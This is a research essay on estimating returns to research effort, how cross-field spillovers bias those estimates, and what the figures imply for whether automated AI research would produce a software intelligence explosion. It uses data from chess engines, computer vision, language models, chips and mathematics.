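The number of possible combinations grows faster than the number of ideas. With N ideas there are N(N − 1)/2 pairs, so 100 ideas give 4,950 pairs and 200 give 19,900. If new ideas appeared in proportion to the number of pairs, φ would be about 2 and growth would be explosive. Weitzman argued that people's capacity to develop combinations eventually limits growth, because there are far more combinations than they can try.

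The number of combinations a field can test also affects the cross-field exponent. Suppose a field and its supplier have 100 ideas each. The field can form 4,950 pairs from its own ideas and 10,000 that combine one of its own with one of the supplier's. If the supplier's ideas double, the field has 67% more pairs. Its researchers could benefit greatly if they had been running out of combinations to try. But if they can test only 500 a year and already have plenty of good candidates, the extra pairs may hardly help. So the exponent could be large in one field and close to zero in another, even if both gain access to the same outside ideas.

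Lee Fleming found in 2001 that inventions using unfamiliar components or combinations were less useful on average but varied more in usefulness. An exponent estimated from averages may therefore miss rare combinations that change a field, such as the neural network that chess programmers adopted from shogi programs.

Bazzichi and colleagues model how AI could affect whether companies combine closely related or distant ideas. In their model, combining distant ideas fails more often but produces a larger advance when it works. AI makes all combinations easier, especially distant ones, which encourages companies to attempt them. But AI also speeds up competitors' research. A successful company earns monopoly profits only until someone else produces a better innovation, so faster research shortens that period and makes a risky search for distant ideas less worthwhile.

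As AI takes over more research tasks, under certain conditions companies first choose more distant ideas, then return to closer ones once automation passes a threshold. After that point, knowledge may still grow faster because innovations arrive more often, but growth can slow if companies shift to closer ideas quickly enough.

Joshua Gans found nearly the opposite order in two models from 2025, in which moderately capable AI encourages scientists to stay in familiar areas and only highly capable AI leads them towards more novel research. The results differ partly because Gans focuses on how well AI fills gaps between known results, whereas Bazzichi and colleagues focus on competition.

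The evidence from real research is also mixed. Hao and others, cited by Bazzichi and colleagues, studied scientific papers from 1980 to 2025. They found that scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not, but the range of topics narrowed by nearly 5%. Hill and Stein, however, found that basic research on proteins with previously unknown structures increased after DeepMind's AlphaFold2 predicted those structures. AI may therefore increase the flow of ideas between some fields while narrowing the range of outside ideas that researchers use in others. In either case, cross-field exponents measured before scientists used AI are an uncertain guide.

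### The effort needed to use outside knowledge

Even a relevant outside discovery helps only if someone in the receiving field understands it. Cohen and Levinthal called the ability to use such discoveries absorptive capacity, and found that a company's own research improves it. Li points out that building it takes deliberate investment, for example in training and research facilities.

Suppose ten of a field's 100 researchers spend all their time following work in other fields. This reduces the field's direct research by 10%. If what they learn makes the other 90 researchers 3% more productive each year, the field's annual output returns to its original level in under four years and is higher from then on. An economist who compared output after two years would conclude that following outside work was a waste, and a company that stopped doing it would look more productive at first.

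Bournakis, Christopoulos and Mallick (2023) found evidence of such differences in data on industries in several countries. The potential gains from foreign knowledge were larger in countries with a better-educated workforce and in industries that did more research. Spillovers were also stronger in high-tech industries than in low-tech ones, though part of that gap could exist because high-tech industries have more relevant foreign research to draw on. In Koschnick's historical data, authors with a university education and fellows of the Royal Society were more likely to draw on other fields. He also found that precise measurement helped practical authors use theoretical knowledge, which suggests that absorptive capacity depends on shared methods as well as individual training.

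If research effort raises absorptive capacity, λ and the cross-field exponents are hard to measure separately. When a field doubles its research staff, some of the extra output may come from outside ideas that the smaller staff had no time to study. In a regression that controls only for the level of outside knowledge, this output would raise the estimate of λ. That estimate would be too high for a field with few useful outside ideas to absorb.

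In the earlier battery example, research productivity fell eightfold when battery technology doubled before the fields it draws on had improved at all. The fall would be smaller if the suddenly enlarged staff could use older results from chemistry and materials science that battery researchers had overlooked. But those results would eventually run out, and progress would again depend on how quickly those fields produce new ones.

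## Estimating the exponent for AI software

In most of this research, software progress means reaching the same performance with less computation. For example, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* reports that better algorithms cut the time needed to train a model as good as GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year.

Researchers estimate r by comparing progress like this with the growth of research. They have done so for chess engines, image recognition, language models and some older kinds of software. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, the published central estimates range from 0.8 to 4, on both sides of the threshold of 1. Much of the spread comes from differences in what researchers count as research and as progress.

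### Chess, where the data are best

The most detailed data are for the chess engine Stockfish. Erdil and colleagues had 255 measurements of its playing strength from 2013 to 2024, and converted each gain in rating into an equivalent reduction in computing time. They measured research input by the number of tests per day on Fishtest, a network of volunteers' computers that tries out proposed changes to the engine. The best fit was a λ of 0.39 and a β of 0.48, which makes r 0.83. The standard error is 0.15, so the true value could easily be 1.

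Testing and efficiency did not rise in step, so λ and β could be estimated separately. In the American productivity data, research and technology rise so closely together that 67 years of figures provide only about as much information as three would for telling the two exponents apart.

Dividing the 55% annual growth in Stockfish's efficiency by the 23% annual growth in testing would have given an r of 2.4. This is too high because it assumes that efficiency growth was not slowing. With the fitted exponents, progress at 55% a year made chess research about 26% harder each year (0.476 × 55), while the extra testing made up for only about 9% (0.392 × 23). Efficiency growth should therefore have been slowing by about 17% a year, towards a long-run rate of 19%.

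The division also attributes all of the progress to growth in testing, but an engine with plenty of room for improvement gets better even when testing stays constant. If volunteers had run the same number of tests every day, Stockfish would still have improved, and the estimate of r would have been infinite because testing growth would have been zero.

The jump in 2020, when Stockfish's developers adopted the neural network NNUE from shogi, explains little of the gap between 2.4 and 0.83. If NNUE doubled the engine's efficiency, roughly as the shogi programmer had predicted, then average growth without it would have been just under 50% a year instead of 55%, and simple division would have given an r of about 2.1.

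Erdil and colleagues allowed for such jumps by adding random variation in which large gains are rare but possible. Their model treats NNUE as a lucky result of chess research. This is better than crediting it to the tests volunteers ran that year, but it still leaves out the contribution from another field.

They also fitted the model to the first 80% of the data and checked it against the rest. The later data were about 16 times as likely under this model as under a version in which testing has no effect, which is a modest advantage. They chose the 80% cut-off so that the first part would include the NNUE jump. Otherwise the comparison would have depended mainly on which version happened to fit a jump better.

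Smaller, more regular borrowing is harder to separate out. If chess programmers picked up useful methods from other fields every year, the estimate would include the gains as returns to chess research. The β of 0.48 is therefore an effective β that reflects any such borrowing, and without outside help r would probably be below 0.83.

### Estimates from a single growth rate

Erdil and colleagues had data only on the average rate of progress for four other kinds of software. They measured research input by the number of people who had published on each subject. SAT solvers, in the third row, look for a way to satisfy a set of logical conditions. Linear programming finds the best plan within given limits, such as the cheapest delivery schedule for a fleet of lorries.

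| Software | Period | Time for efficiency to double | r from dividing growth rates | Central estimate of r (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 2012–2022 | 9 months | 1.45 | 1.44 (0.82–2.42) |
| Reinforcement learning | 2015–2019 | 11 months | 1.66 | 1.58 (0.46–3.67) |
| SAT solvers | 1997–2018 | 2 years | 4.17 | 3.54 (1.28–6.90) |
| Linear programming | 1998–2018 | 6.3 years | 1.51 | 1.08 (0.25–3.10) |

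The intervals come from Bayesian inference, which starts with a wide range of possible exponents and gives more weight to those that fit the data. Before seeing any data, Erdil and colleagues put r between 0.03 and 37.5 with 90% probability. A single growth rate narrowed this range a great deal, but it cannot show whether progress was speeding up or slowing down. That difference accounted for the gap between the estimates of 0.83 and 2.4 in chess. Most of the central estimates are close to the results of simple division. If these fields were slowing as chess was, their true r would be lower.

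The estimate for SAT solvers is the highest and has the weakest data. Nobody had directly measured how fast the algorithms improved, so Erdil and colleagues inferred it from a study which found that algorithms contributed at least as much to progress as hardware did. They combined this finding with the two-year doubling time of Moore's law to get a two-year doubling time for the algorithms.

The separate exponents are also hard to believe. The central values of λ run from 1.26 to 2.14, which would mean that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the flow of ideas. The estimates of r could still be reasonable, because if λ and β are both too high, the errors partly cancel when one is divided by the other.

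Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) also compared doubling times with the growth of research inputs and estimated a range of 1 to 4. A later Forethought estimate for computer vision alone was 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6.

### Language models

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, tried two measures of research on language models. Using the first, the number of published papers, they estimated r at 1.89, with a 90% interval of 1.07 to 3.21. The same method gave 1.26 for computer vision.

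The second measure combined staff and computing power at OpenAI from 2022 to 2025. Staff grew about 2.3-fold a year and computing power 3.7-fold, while language-model software improved about threefold. Rates this large have to be compared using logarithms. The natural logarithms are 0.85 for staff, 1.3 for computing power and 1.1 for software. Ho and Whitfill gave computing power a weight of two thirds, roughly its share of OpenAI's research spending, on the assumption that a company spends more on the inputs that contribute more. The calculation is then

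growth of research input = 0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85 = 1.15

r = 1.1 ÷ 1.15 = 0.96

The weight on computing power is uncertain, but it has little effect on r. OpenAI's 2024 budget of $700 million for salaries and $1 billion for research computing implies a weight of 59%. The weight rises to about 75% if we count only research staff but include their shares in the company and a broader set of research costs. Across this range, r falls only from 0.99 to 0.93.

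The estimated r for language models is about twice as high when research input is measured by published papers as when it is measured by one company's staff and computers. Paper counts leave out much of the engineering at AI companies, while counting only one company's inputs leaves out the outside researchers whose published work the company uses.

Later estimates are also close to 1. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* estimates r at about 1, assuming that research inputs and software efficiency both triple each year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* puts r at 1.07, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52. It divides a 2.5-fold yearly gain in efficiency by staff growth of about 2.4-fold. The efficiency figure pools three estimates for training and one for inference. The two rates cover different periods, since the staff figures begin in late 2022 and the inference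 figures in April 2024.

Although these results are similar, estimates of how fast software improves differ widely. The table shows rates that the two papers collected. The last column assumes in every row that research input triples each year, to isolate the effect of the rate.

| Measure of software progress | Yearly improvement | r |
|---|---|---|
| Training gains that do not depend on scale | 1.09-fold | 0.08 |
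| Pretraining, small models | 1.5-fold | 0.37 |
| Pretraining, frontier models | 2.5-fold | 0.83 |
| Pretraining to a fixed performance | 3-fold | 1.00 |
| Inference at a fixed test score | 3.2-fold | 1.06 |
| All stages of training | 3.5-fold | 1.14 |
| All stages, highest estimate | 10-fold | 2.10 |

### Progress that appears only at large scale

The three lowest rates in the table come from Gundlach and colleagues, who found that the Transformer's advantage over older designs grows with computing power. They accounted for a 6,930-fold improvement in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* reports that changes that depend on scale contributed a factor of 2,700, which leaves a factor of only about 2.6 that would have been available at any scale.

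The 1.09-fold rate is too low even for a model that holds hardware fixed, because it leaves out the invention of the Transformer. AI researchers with a fixed stock of chips could still discover something as valuable and use it immediately on models as large as today's. The 2.5-fold rate for frontier models is a better estimate, and gives an r of 0.83. The usual threefold rate gives an r of 1, but it may include gains from growing scale.

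This assumes that researchers can find such improvements without ever-larger experiments. Josephson's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* describes University of Chicago research finding that the algorithms that help most at large scale also take the most computing power to find and validate. If so, progress at a fixed frontier scale would also slow once hardware stopped growing, and 0.83 would be too high.

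### Hardware as a research input and as outside knowledge

Hardware contributes to software research in two ways. Experiments use up computing power just as they use up researchers' time, so computing power is a research input. Better chip design is knowledge from outside the field, which every software researcher can use without leaving less for the others.

Leaving experiments out of the research input makes the estimate of r too high whenever computing power grows faster than staff. Computing power did grow faster at OpenAI, where counting only staff would raise the estimate from 0.96 to 1.29. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* also counts only staff, and estimates r at 1.07. Including OpenAI's growth in computing power would lower that estimate to about 0.8.

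None of these estimates includes the computing power that researchers now also use to run AI assistants. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. If the assistants do useful research, total research input has recently grown much faster than it appears from staff and experiments alone. An estimate that used recent data but left out the assistants would then overstate the returns to research.

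Ignoring improvements in chip design, like ignoring any other inflow, makes the estimate of r too high for a world where those improvements stop. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* warns of this bias because computing power and research effort grew together, and some of the progress credited to software may have needed the extra computing power.

An estimate can also count better chips twice, once in research input and again in a separate term for chip design. Suppose a company spends the same amount on experiments every year, and better chips let each dollar buy 40% more computation each year. If the estimate measures research input in computation, that input grows 40% a year and already includes the better chips. The separate term should then cover only what the amount of computation misses, such as larger memories that make new kinds of model practical. If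 the estimate measures research input in dollars, that input does not grow, and the benefit of better chips appears as higher research productivity, so a separate term for chip design belongs in the equation.

The first role of hardware matters even more once AI does the research, because the number of AI researchers can then grow much faster than the number of chips. Ho and Whitfill worked out what happens if the chips available for experiments stay fixed. With computing power's weight at two thirds, researchers have a weight of only one third, so doubling their number raises research input by 26%. The returns that decide whether progress accelerates are then a third of the measured r:

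| Measure of research | Measured r | With experimental computing fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Papers on language models | 1.89 | 0.63 |
| Papers on computer vision | 1.26 | 0.42 |
| Staff and computing power at OpenAI | 0.96 | 0.32 |

All three are well below 1. The weight on computing power hardly affected the measured r, but it is important now. The last figure would be 0.40 with a weight of 59% and 0.23 with a weight of 75%.

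*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* points out that better software could loosen this limit by reducing the compute each experiment needs. But past software progress did this too, and the measured β already includes that benefit. This effect would raise the figures in the last column only if each gain in software now reduced the compute needed by more than it used to. Other ways around the limit would be new, such as using small experiments to predict more reliably what will work in large models.

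### How well researchers can replace computing power

Dividing r by three assumes that extra researchers can make up for a lack of computing power to a moderate degree. If they can do so easily, the reduction in r shrinks as their numbers grow. If they can't, research input soon stops rising, and even a high r will not produce an explosion.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how easily computing power and researchers can replace each other. Using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, they compared changes in the companies' mix of the two with changes in their relative price. Suppose computing power becomes half as expensive relative to researchers. If companies respond by using four times as much of it per researcher, each can easily replace the other, but if they hardly change the mix,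 they need both.

Whether Whitfill and Wu found that computing can substitute for researchers depended on how they treated the size of experiments. The two looked like good substitutes when they counted all research computing alike, but like strong complements when they allowed for the possibility that useful experiments must be close to the size of frontier models. If the two are strong complements, more of one is of little use without more of the other.

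These results can differ so much because frontier models have grown faster than the supply of chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* estimates that training runs grow four- to fivefold a year and total chip capacity about 3.3-fold. At those rates, the number of frontier-sized experiments that companies can run falls by roughly a quarter each year, although their total computing power rises steeply.

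Counting only frontier-sized experiments would also raise the measured r, because research input by that measure would have grown very slowly while software improved threefold a year. But this higher r would not make an explosion more likely, because there would be too few chips to run the experiments that additional AI researchers needed.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* calls Whitfill and Wu's findings inconclusive, and says it is unclear whether experiments have to grow along with the models. The Chicago research that Josephson describes suggests that the most valuable experiments do. Ho and Whitfill propose a direct test that would give research teams randomly chosen computing budgets and compare how many improvements they find. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests the cheaper option of asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice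 the staff, twice the computing power, or both.

Even with enough chips, some experiments cannot start until others finish. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that such limits on parallel work make a low r more informative than a high one. If software has improved more slowly than research inputs have grown, his model rules out an explosion on fixed inputs. If software has improved faster, an explosion also requires tools for coordinating researchers to improve quickly enough, and past growth rates cannot show whether they will.

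### Inflows from other fields

None of the estimates of r for software holds the technology of other fields fixed, so they all reflect an effective β. Software benefits from advances in many other fields. Ho and Whitfill give the example of residual connections, links that let information skip layers of a neural network. Language models use them, but the idea owes a great deal to work on computer vision. SAT solvers and linear programming draw on mathematics, and almost all software benefits from better compilers, the programs that turn code into instructions for a chip.

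As with wheat and chips, the correction for inflows is larger where progress is slow. Suppose compilers and other general tools make researchers 5% more productive each year in both computer vision and linear programming, and λ is 1. Using the figures from simple division, removing this help lowers r for computer vision from 1.45 to 1.34. For linear programming, an older kind of software whose efficiency grows only about 11% a year, it lowers r from 1.51 to 0.90, which is below the threshold.

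Ho and Whitfill suggest that spillovers from academic research bias estimates of r downwards, which seems to contradict this. Academic research probably grows more slowly than research at AI companies, so including it would lower the measured growth of research input and raise the estimate of r. Both arguments are right but apply to different situations.

Suppose academic research grows at 0.5 in logarithms, compared with 1.15 for OpenAI's research, and the two contribute equally to OpenAI's software. Total input then grows at about 0.83, so r is 1.33 if companies and universities expand together. If only OpenAI expands, half of the input stays constant, and r is 0.67. The measured 0.96 is therefore too low if both expand and too high if only OpenAI does. Both errors shrink if academic ideas contribute less, and Ho and Whitfill note that they might, because methods tested on small models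 may not work on frontier ones.

### Checking a published estimate

A reader can check a published r for software in five steps:

- Check whether the research count includes the people who made the largest improvements. If many are missing, find out how fast their research grew and whether the forecast assumes that it will keep growing.
- Find the unit of progress. For a forecast of self-improving software, training efficiency may be a fair substitute for the number of AI researchers that the chips can run, but chess ratings and test scores need converting first.
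- Look for missing inputs, especially computing power for experiments and for AI assistants. If a missing input grew faster than the ones in the count, r is too high. Check too whether the forecast lets that input grow.
- List what the field gets from chips, mathematics, general software tools and related problems, and correct the effective β for these inflows to get the own β.
- Check whether progress was steady. If growth was slowing, as in chess, dividing growth rates makes r too high, and if growth was speeding up, it makes r too low. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, may have sped up progress in language models. Some gains also have a ceiling. Code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast, however many researchers work on it.

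## Choosing the exponent for a forecast of automated AI research

The published values of r for AI software come from a period when people did the research and other fields kept improving. These values may be too high for a forecast in which AI takes over research in software alone, because software may then improve faster than the fields that help it. They may be about right if AI takes over research in those fields too, since the fields may then keep pace with software.

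### Automating software first, then its supplier

Suppose AI software has a single supplier field, programming tools such as compilers, and that before automation:

- software's own β is 1.2, and λ is 1 in both fields
- a 1% improvement in tools makes software researchers 0.5% more productive
- the number of software researchers grows 38% a year, and tools improve 20% a year

Growth in researchers and help from tools add up to 38 + 0.5 × 20 = 48. Dividing by the own β of 1.2 gives software growth of 40% a year. An analyst who knows only the growth rates of software and its researchers will calculate a measured r of 40 ÷ 38 = 1.05, which implies an effective β of 0.95. The own r is 1 ÷ 1.2 = 0.83, which is on the other side of the threshold for acceleration.

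Now AI takes over all software research, running on a fixed stock of chips, while people continue to improve tools by 20% a year. The amount of software research then grows as fast as software itself. If software grows at a steady rate g, the forces balance when

g + 0.5 × 20 = 1.2 × g

so 0.2 × g = 10, and g = 50% a year.

Software eventually grows at a steady rate, somewhat faster than before. Putting the measured r of 1.05 into the one-field model would have given a growth rate that keeps rising until it becomes infinite. That forecast is wrong because it assumes that tools improve faster whenever software does.

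Now suppose AI also takes over research on tools, whose own β is 2, and that tools benefit from software only through the extra AI researchers. Tools then tend to grow half as fast as software. For each percentage point of software growth, AI researchers add 1 point to the growth of software research and better tools add 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, while diminishing returns subtract 1.2. Since 1.25 is more than 1.2, no steady growth rate is possible, and growth becomes hyperbolic.

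The measured r now gives the right answer because tools also grew half as fast as software before automation. If tools' own β were above 2.5, tools would add less than 0.2, and growth would eventually fade even with both fields automated.

The forecasts differ little at first if AI just replaces the existing staff. If software growth starts at 40% a year, it rises to 50% after ten years using the measured r, and to 46% using the correct calculation for software-only automation. But AI could supply much more research than the people it replaces. The table assumes ten times as much in every field that AI takes over, so software growth starts at 400% a year. The rates are continuously compounded, so a year at 400% would multiply software about 55-fold.

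| Years after automation | Forecast from the measured r | Only software automated | Software and tools automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 400% | 400% | 400% |
| 1 | 500% | 240% | 480% |
| 2 | 670% | 180% | 600% |
| 4 | 2,000% | 120% | 1,140% |
| Eventually | infinite after 5 years | tends to 50% | infinite after about 6 years |

Even when only software is automated, software improves about 21-fold in the first year, compared with about 1.5-fold in the year before. An r below 1 rules out sustained acceleration but still allows a very large burst of progress.

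The example also assumes that researchers always have enough computing power for experiments. If experiments had two thirds of the weight in research input and the computing power for them stayed fixed, AI researchers would add only a third of a point for each point of software growth. The balance for software-only automation would then be g ÷ 3 + 10 = 1.2 × g, and software growth would settle at about 11.5% a year, far below its rate before automation.

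### Partial automation across the economy

AI will probably take over some research tasks in many fields before it takes over all of them in any one. Davidson and colleagues model this with a network of fields, use the spectral-radius test for feedback between them, and add two effects of AI. Better AI does more of the research in each field, and it raises economic output, part of which pays for more research and chips. Growth becomes explosive if the technological and economic feedback together push the spectral radius above 1.

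They use an r of about 1 for software, 5 for hardware and 0.32 for the rest of the economy. The last two match the β of 0.2 for chips and 3.1 for the American economy in Bloom and colleagues' work. With these values, growth becomes explosive if AI automates any of the following:

- about 13% of tasks in every sector
- 20% of hardware research and nothing else
- about 100% of software research and nothing else

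Suppose the effective amount of AI labour depends on the quality of software, the quality of chips and the number of chips, and that a 1% rise in AI labour raises research input in a field by 1% times the share of tasks that AI does there. Hardware research has an r of 5, so if AI does 20% of it, 1% more AI labour eventually improves hardware by 0.2 × 5 = 1%, which raises AI labour by another 1%. Software research has an r of 1, so it reaches this threshold only when AI does all of it.

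If AI does the same share of research in both fields, the threshold is 1 ÷ (1 + 5), or about 17%. Economic feedback lowers it further. If AI also does that share of the work of producing goods, capital has an exponent of one third, and the number of chips grows in line with output, the feedback through output adds about 1.5 to the returns of 6, so the threshold is 1 ÷ 7.5, or about 13%.

Davidson and colleagues also ran a simulation, calibrated to recent AI progress, in which AI does all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors. The model reaches infinity within six years. By the same arithmetic, software alone is exactly at the threshold, and the 5% elsewhere adds about 0.3. Hardware contributes 0.25 of that, which is 5% of its r of 5.

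The high r for hardware also makes the result less sensitive to a shortage of experiments. With Ho and Whitfill's r of 0.96 for software, the total falls from 1.3 to about 0.85 if experiments have two thirds of the weight in software research and the computing power for them grows only as chips improve and multiply. The explosion then disappears, but it returns if AI does 6.5% of the work elsewhere instead of 5%. The forecast therefore depends heavily on whether hardware has an r of 5. That value comes from a long period of growth in transistor density, which only partly determines how much AI work a chip can do.

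### Spillovers left out and spillovers counted twice

Davidson and colleagues set direct spillovers between research fields to zero in their calibration. Better hardware therefore supplies more AI researchers but gives software researchers no new ideas. They warn that leaving out spillovers can make a model miss an explosion, which is right if each field's exponent is its own β. In the example with programming tools, software's r of 0.83 is too low for an explosion on its own, but the two fields together explode once AI does the research in both.

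A forecaster can also make the opposite error. The r of about 1 for software comes from data that already include help from other fields, so a forecaster who uses it and adds a spillover term counts that help twice. With the example's numbers and both fields automated, using the effective β of 0.95 instead of the own β would give returns of 1.25 ÷ 0.95 = 1.32. The correct calculation gives 1.25 ÷ 1.2 = 1.04. Both are above the threshold, but the forecast with double counting would accelerate far more quickly.

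A measured r with zero spillovers avoids double counting, but it assumes that suppliers keep growing as fast relative to software as they did in the past. Chip density grew 35% a year while language-model software improved threefold a year, or 110% in logarithms, so hardware grew about a third as fast as software. In the simulation, AI does 5% of hardware research, so that ratio would eventually fall to about a quarter. The drop is small, so the measured r may be a fair approximation there. It would be a poor one if AI did all the software research and people did everything else.

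### Arguments for using each exponent

Forethought uses **the r measured for software** to argue that a software intelligence explosion is possible. It is the only exponent in the debate that has been estimated from AI software itself. Estimating the own β would require cross-field exponents that nobody has measured for AI. But r leaves out one benefit of better software, which is that AI systems can do things they couldn't do before. Ord points out that a model based on efficiency describes an explosion in the amount of labour, and is something of a lower bound because AI could also work on making itself more intelligent.

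*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* is more cautious about adding the two kinds of progress together. In its model, efficiency is how much research AI can do with a given amount of computing power on tasks it already performs, and capability is the share of research tasks it can perform. The tasks are complements, so a shortage of work on some tasks limits how much work on the others adds to research output. Even unlimited AI labour raises output only about 6-fold if people still have to do half of the tasks, and about 370-fold if they have to do a tenth.

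An explosion in this model requires the returns to efficiency and the returns to capability both to exceed 1. The returns to efficiency are λη/β, where η (eta) is the percentage rise in efficiency when AI technology improves by 1%. The returns to capability are λμ/((1 − σ)β), where μ (mu) is the percentage fall in the share of tasks that only people can do, for the same improvement, and σ (sigma) measures how easily work on one task can replace work on another. The paper estimates σ at 0.61 and bases the speed of capability progress on METR's time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that an AI system completes half the time.

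Capability returns are estimated at 3.45 (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) and efficiency returns at 1.07, as reported earlier. Both conditions hold in 49% of simulations, and efficiency is the weaker of the two in 80% of simulations. When the simulations are divided into fifths by the speed of efficiency progress, the share with an explosion rises from 0% in the slowest fifth to 85% in the fastest.

This value is so close to 1 that help from other fields could easily matter. If λ is 1, outside progress that made software researchers 6% more productive each year would lower software's own r for efficiency from 1.07 to 1. That much outside help seems quite plausible.

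*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* directly estimates whether AI software is improving itself fast enough today for progress to sustain its own acceleration. It measures AI capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, and calculates that each extra point would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. Reports of how much AI speeds up engineers suggest a gain of about 9% per point since the launch of coding agents. This estimate is rough and has been rising, so it could pass 15% soon. The 15% threshold depends on a measured return to research, and would be higher if outside help had inflated that return.

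**The own r with suppliers unchanged** is the better choice for a company that suddenly automates its software research while the rest of the world carries on as before. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* holds the stock of chips fixed because more chips are unlikely to become part of the feedback over the short periods people worry about. The same reasoning applies to ideas from fields where people still do the research, since those fields have little time to respond within a few months.

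Suppliers that grow at their old pace still help, and a forecast should include their contribution, though it matters less the faster software improves. In the example, tools improving 20% a year contribute 10 percentage points, which is a large part of the total when software grows 40% a year and a tiny part when it grows 400%. If tools stopped improving, each doubling of software would take 15% longer than the one before. The eleventh doubling would take four times as long as the first, so growth would slow gradually from a pace that could be very high.

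Researchers would have to guess the own r, which is the practical objection to using it, but they can try several sizes of inflow and see whether any plausible one moves the forecast across the threshold. With Ho and Whitfill's r of 1.89 from published papers, the forecast crosses the threshold only if almost half of what drives software progress comes from outside. With an r of 1.07, about 7% is enough.

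The aggregate r is a cautious reference for AI software. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* notes that diminishing returns appear in fields as different as computer hardware, agriculture and drug development. AI software has a short record, which may cover an unusually easy period. The economy's record includes many technologies that progressed quickly at first and then slowed, as well as the new ones that replaced them.

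With an r of 0.32 (a β of 3.1 and a λ of 1), each doubling of software on fixed chips takes 4.3 times as long as the previous one. If the first takes a month, the fifth takes 28 years. Software efficiency has shown nothing like this slowdown so far, and the economy's β describes productivity, not the number of AI researchers that a chip can run. The economy-wide figure is therefore a poor central estimate, but it is useful for testing how far a conclusion depends on optimism about software.

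An r of 0.32 isn't a cautious choice if AI automates most work across the economy. Capital (computers and robots) can then replace labour in producing goods, so the exponent on capital approaches 1. Growth becomes hyperbolic when r plus this exponent exceeds 1, so an r of 0.32 would be more than enough if output can be reinvested in more machines. If hardware is fixed, the same r implies a rapid slowdown.

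**A network of fields** can represent AI doing all the research in one field, a little in another and none in a third. The other three choices are special cases of it. Davidson and colleagues use this approach, and *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* builds on it. However, it requires many exponents, most of which nobody has measured. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, including economic feedback adds five more. The paper leaves most of that feedback out of its empirical analysis because it will be slower than the feedback within software research.

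Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) uses a simpler version with three feedback loops, and gives rough odds that each could sustain acceleration once AI does all the work:

| What AI improves | Estimated r | Odds that it accelerates alone | Odds when combined with the rows above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | around 1, possibly slightly higher | 50% | – |
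| Chip technology | comfortably above 1 | 65% | 75% |
| Chip production | robustly above 1 | 80% | 90% |

For chip technology, Forethought starts from an r of about 5 for all research inputs and lowers it to about 3 because human thinking accounts for perhaps 60% of those inputs. It then roughly doubles r because better chips also allow more capable AI models, and reduces it to about 4 because easy ideas will run out. It lowers r further because experts think current chips are close to fundamental limits. The odds of 65% are low for an r that starts so far above the threshold, which suggests that Forethought gives these limits considerable weight.

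Chip production has high odds for a different reason. If robots can build everything a chip factory needs, including more robots, twice as many robots can produce twice as much. Any improvement in robot design then pushes the returns above 1.

Forethought adds the r values of the loops together, as in Davidson and colleagues' threshold for automating several fields. If the probabilities for software and chip technology were independent, the chance that at least one was sufficient on its own would be 82.5%. Forethought's 75% is lower because the same factors could weaken both, for example if greater intelligence turned out to help little with research. All of the probabilities exclude regulation and other decisions to slow AI down.

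### Whether suppliers would keep pace

Whether the measured r or the own r is closer to the truth depends on the relative speed of suppliers, but even when a supplier speeds up, the benefits take time to arrive. Liu and Ma estimate that the effect of a patent on other industries halves every four years, which implies that about 16% of the eventual benefit arrives within one year. In the example with both fields automated, software improves about 80-fold during that year. If the same delay applied, most of the burst would be over before software benefited much from the automated research on tools, and progress at first would look more like the forecast with only software automated.

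Automated researchers could shorten the delay. Some of those four years went into people noticing a result, learning an unfamiliar subject and persuading colleagues to try it. An AI system can read a whole field's papers quickly, and every copy can have the same knowledge. AI would save much less time where someone has to build a new machine or wait for a material to age.

Software researchers may also have overlooked useful ideas from other fields, like the neural network that chess programmers eventually took from shogi. Suppose these ideas are worth as much as doubling the quality of the researchers' tools. With a cross-field exponent of 0.5, adopting them would make AI researchers 41% more productive. At an own β of 1.2, that would offset the slowdown from diminishing returns until software was 5.7 times as good. Ideas worth two doublings would offset it until software was 32 times as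 good. This could keep an explosion going for a while even if no supplier improved, but researchers can gain from adopting each idea only once.

Mathematics is a recent case of AI greatly accelerating a supplier field. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that AI systems, or people relying heavily on them, solved dozens of open problems within a few months, including the Riemann hypothesis, which the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved with Anthropic's Claude models in November.

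The speed extends beyond a few famous problems. In October, OpenAI released results on 372 open problems from most broad areas of mathematics. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that the model fully solved 63% of them and solved special cases of another 27%. Each result took about three hours of ordinary computing, which they estimate very roughly cost $100 to $1,000. Only 21% of the results were counterexamples, so most proved or disproved a general statement by argument.

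These results would speed up AI software only if software researchers could use them. The computer scientist Aaronson (2026) writes in *The Mathocalypse* that he knows of no direct practical implications. One result is a faster algorithm for the Fourier transform, which breaks a signal into its frequencies and has many uses in computing. It lowers the power on the logarithm in the formula for running time from 1 to 0.9999999999999. For a list of a billion numbers, that saves less than a trillionth of the running time, before counting any overhead.

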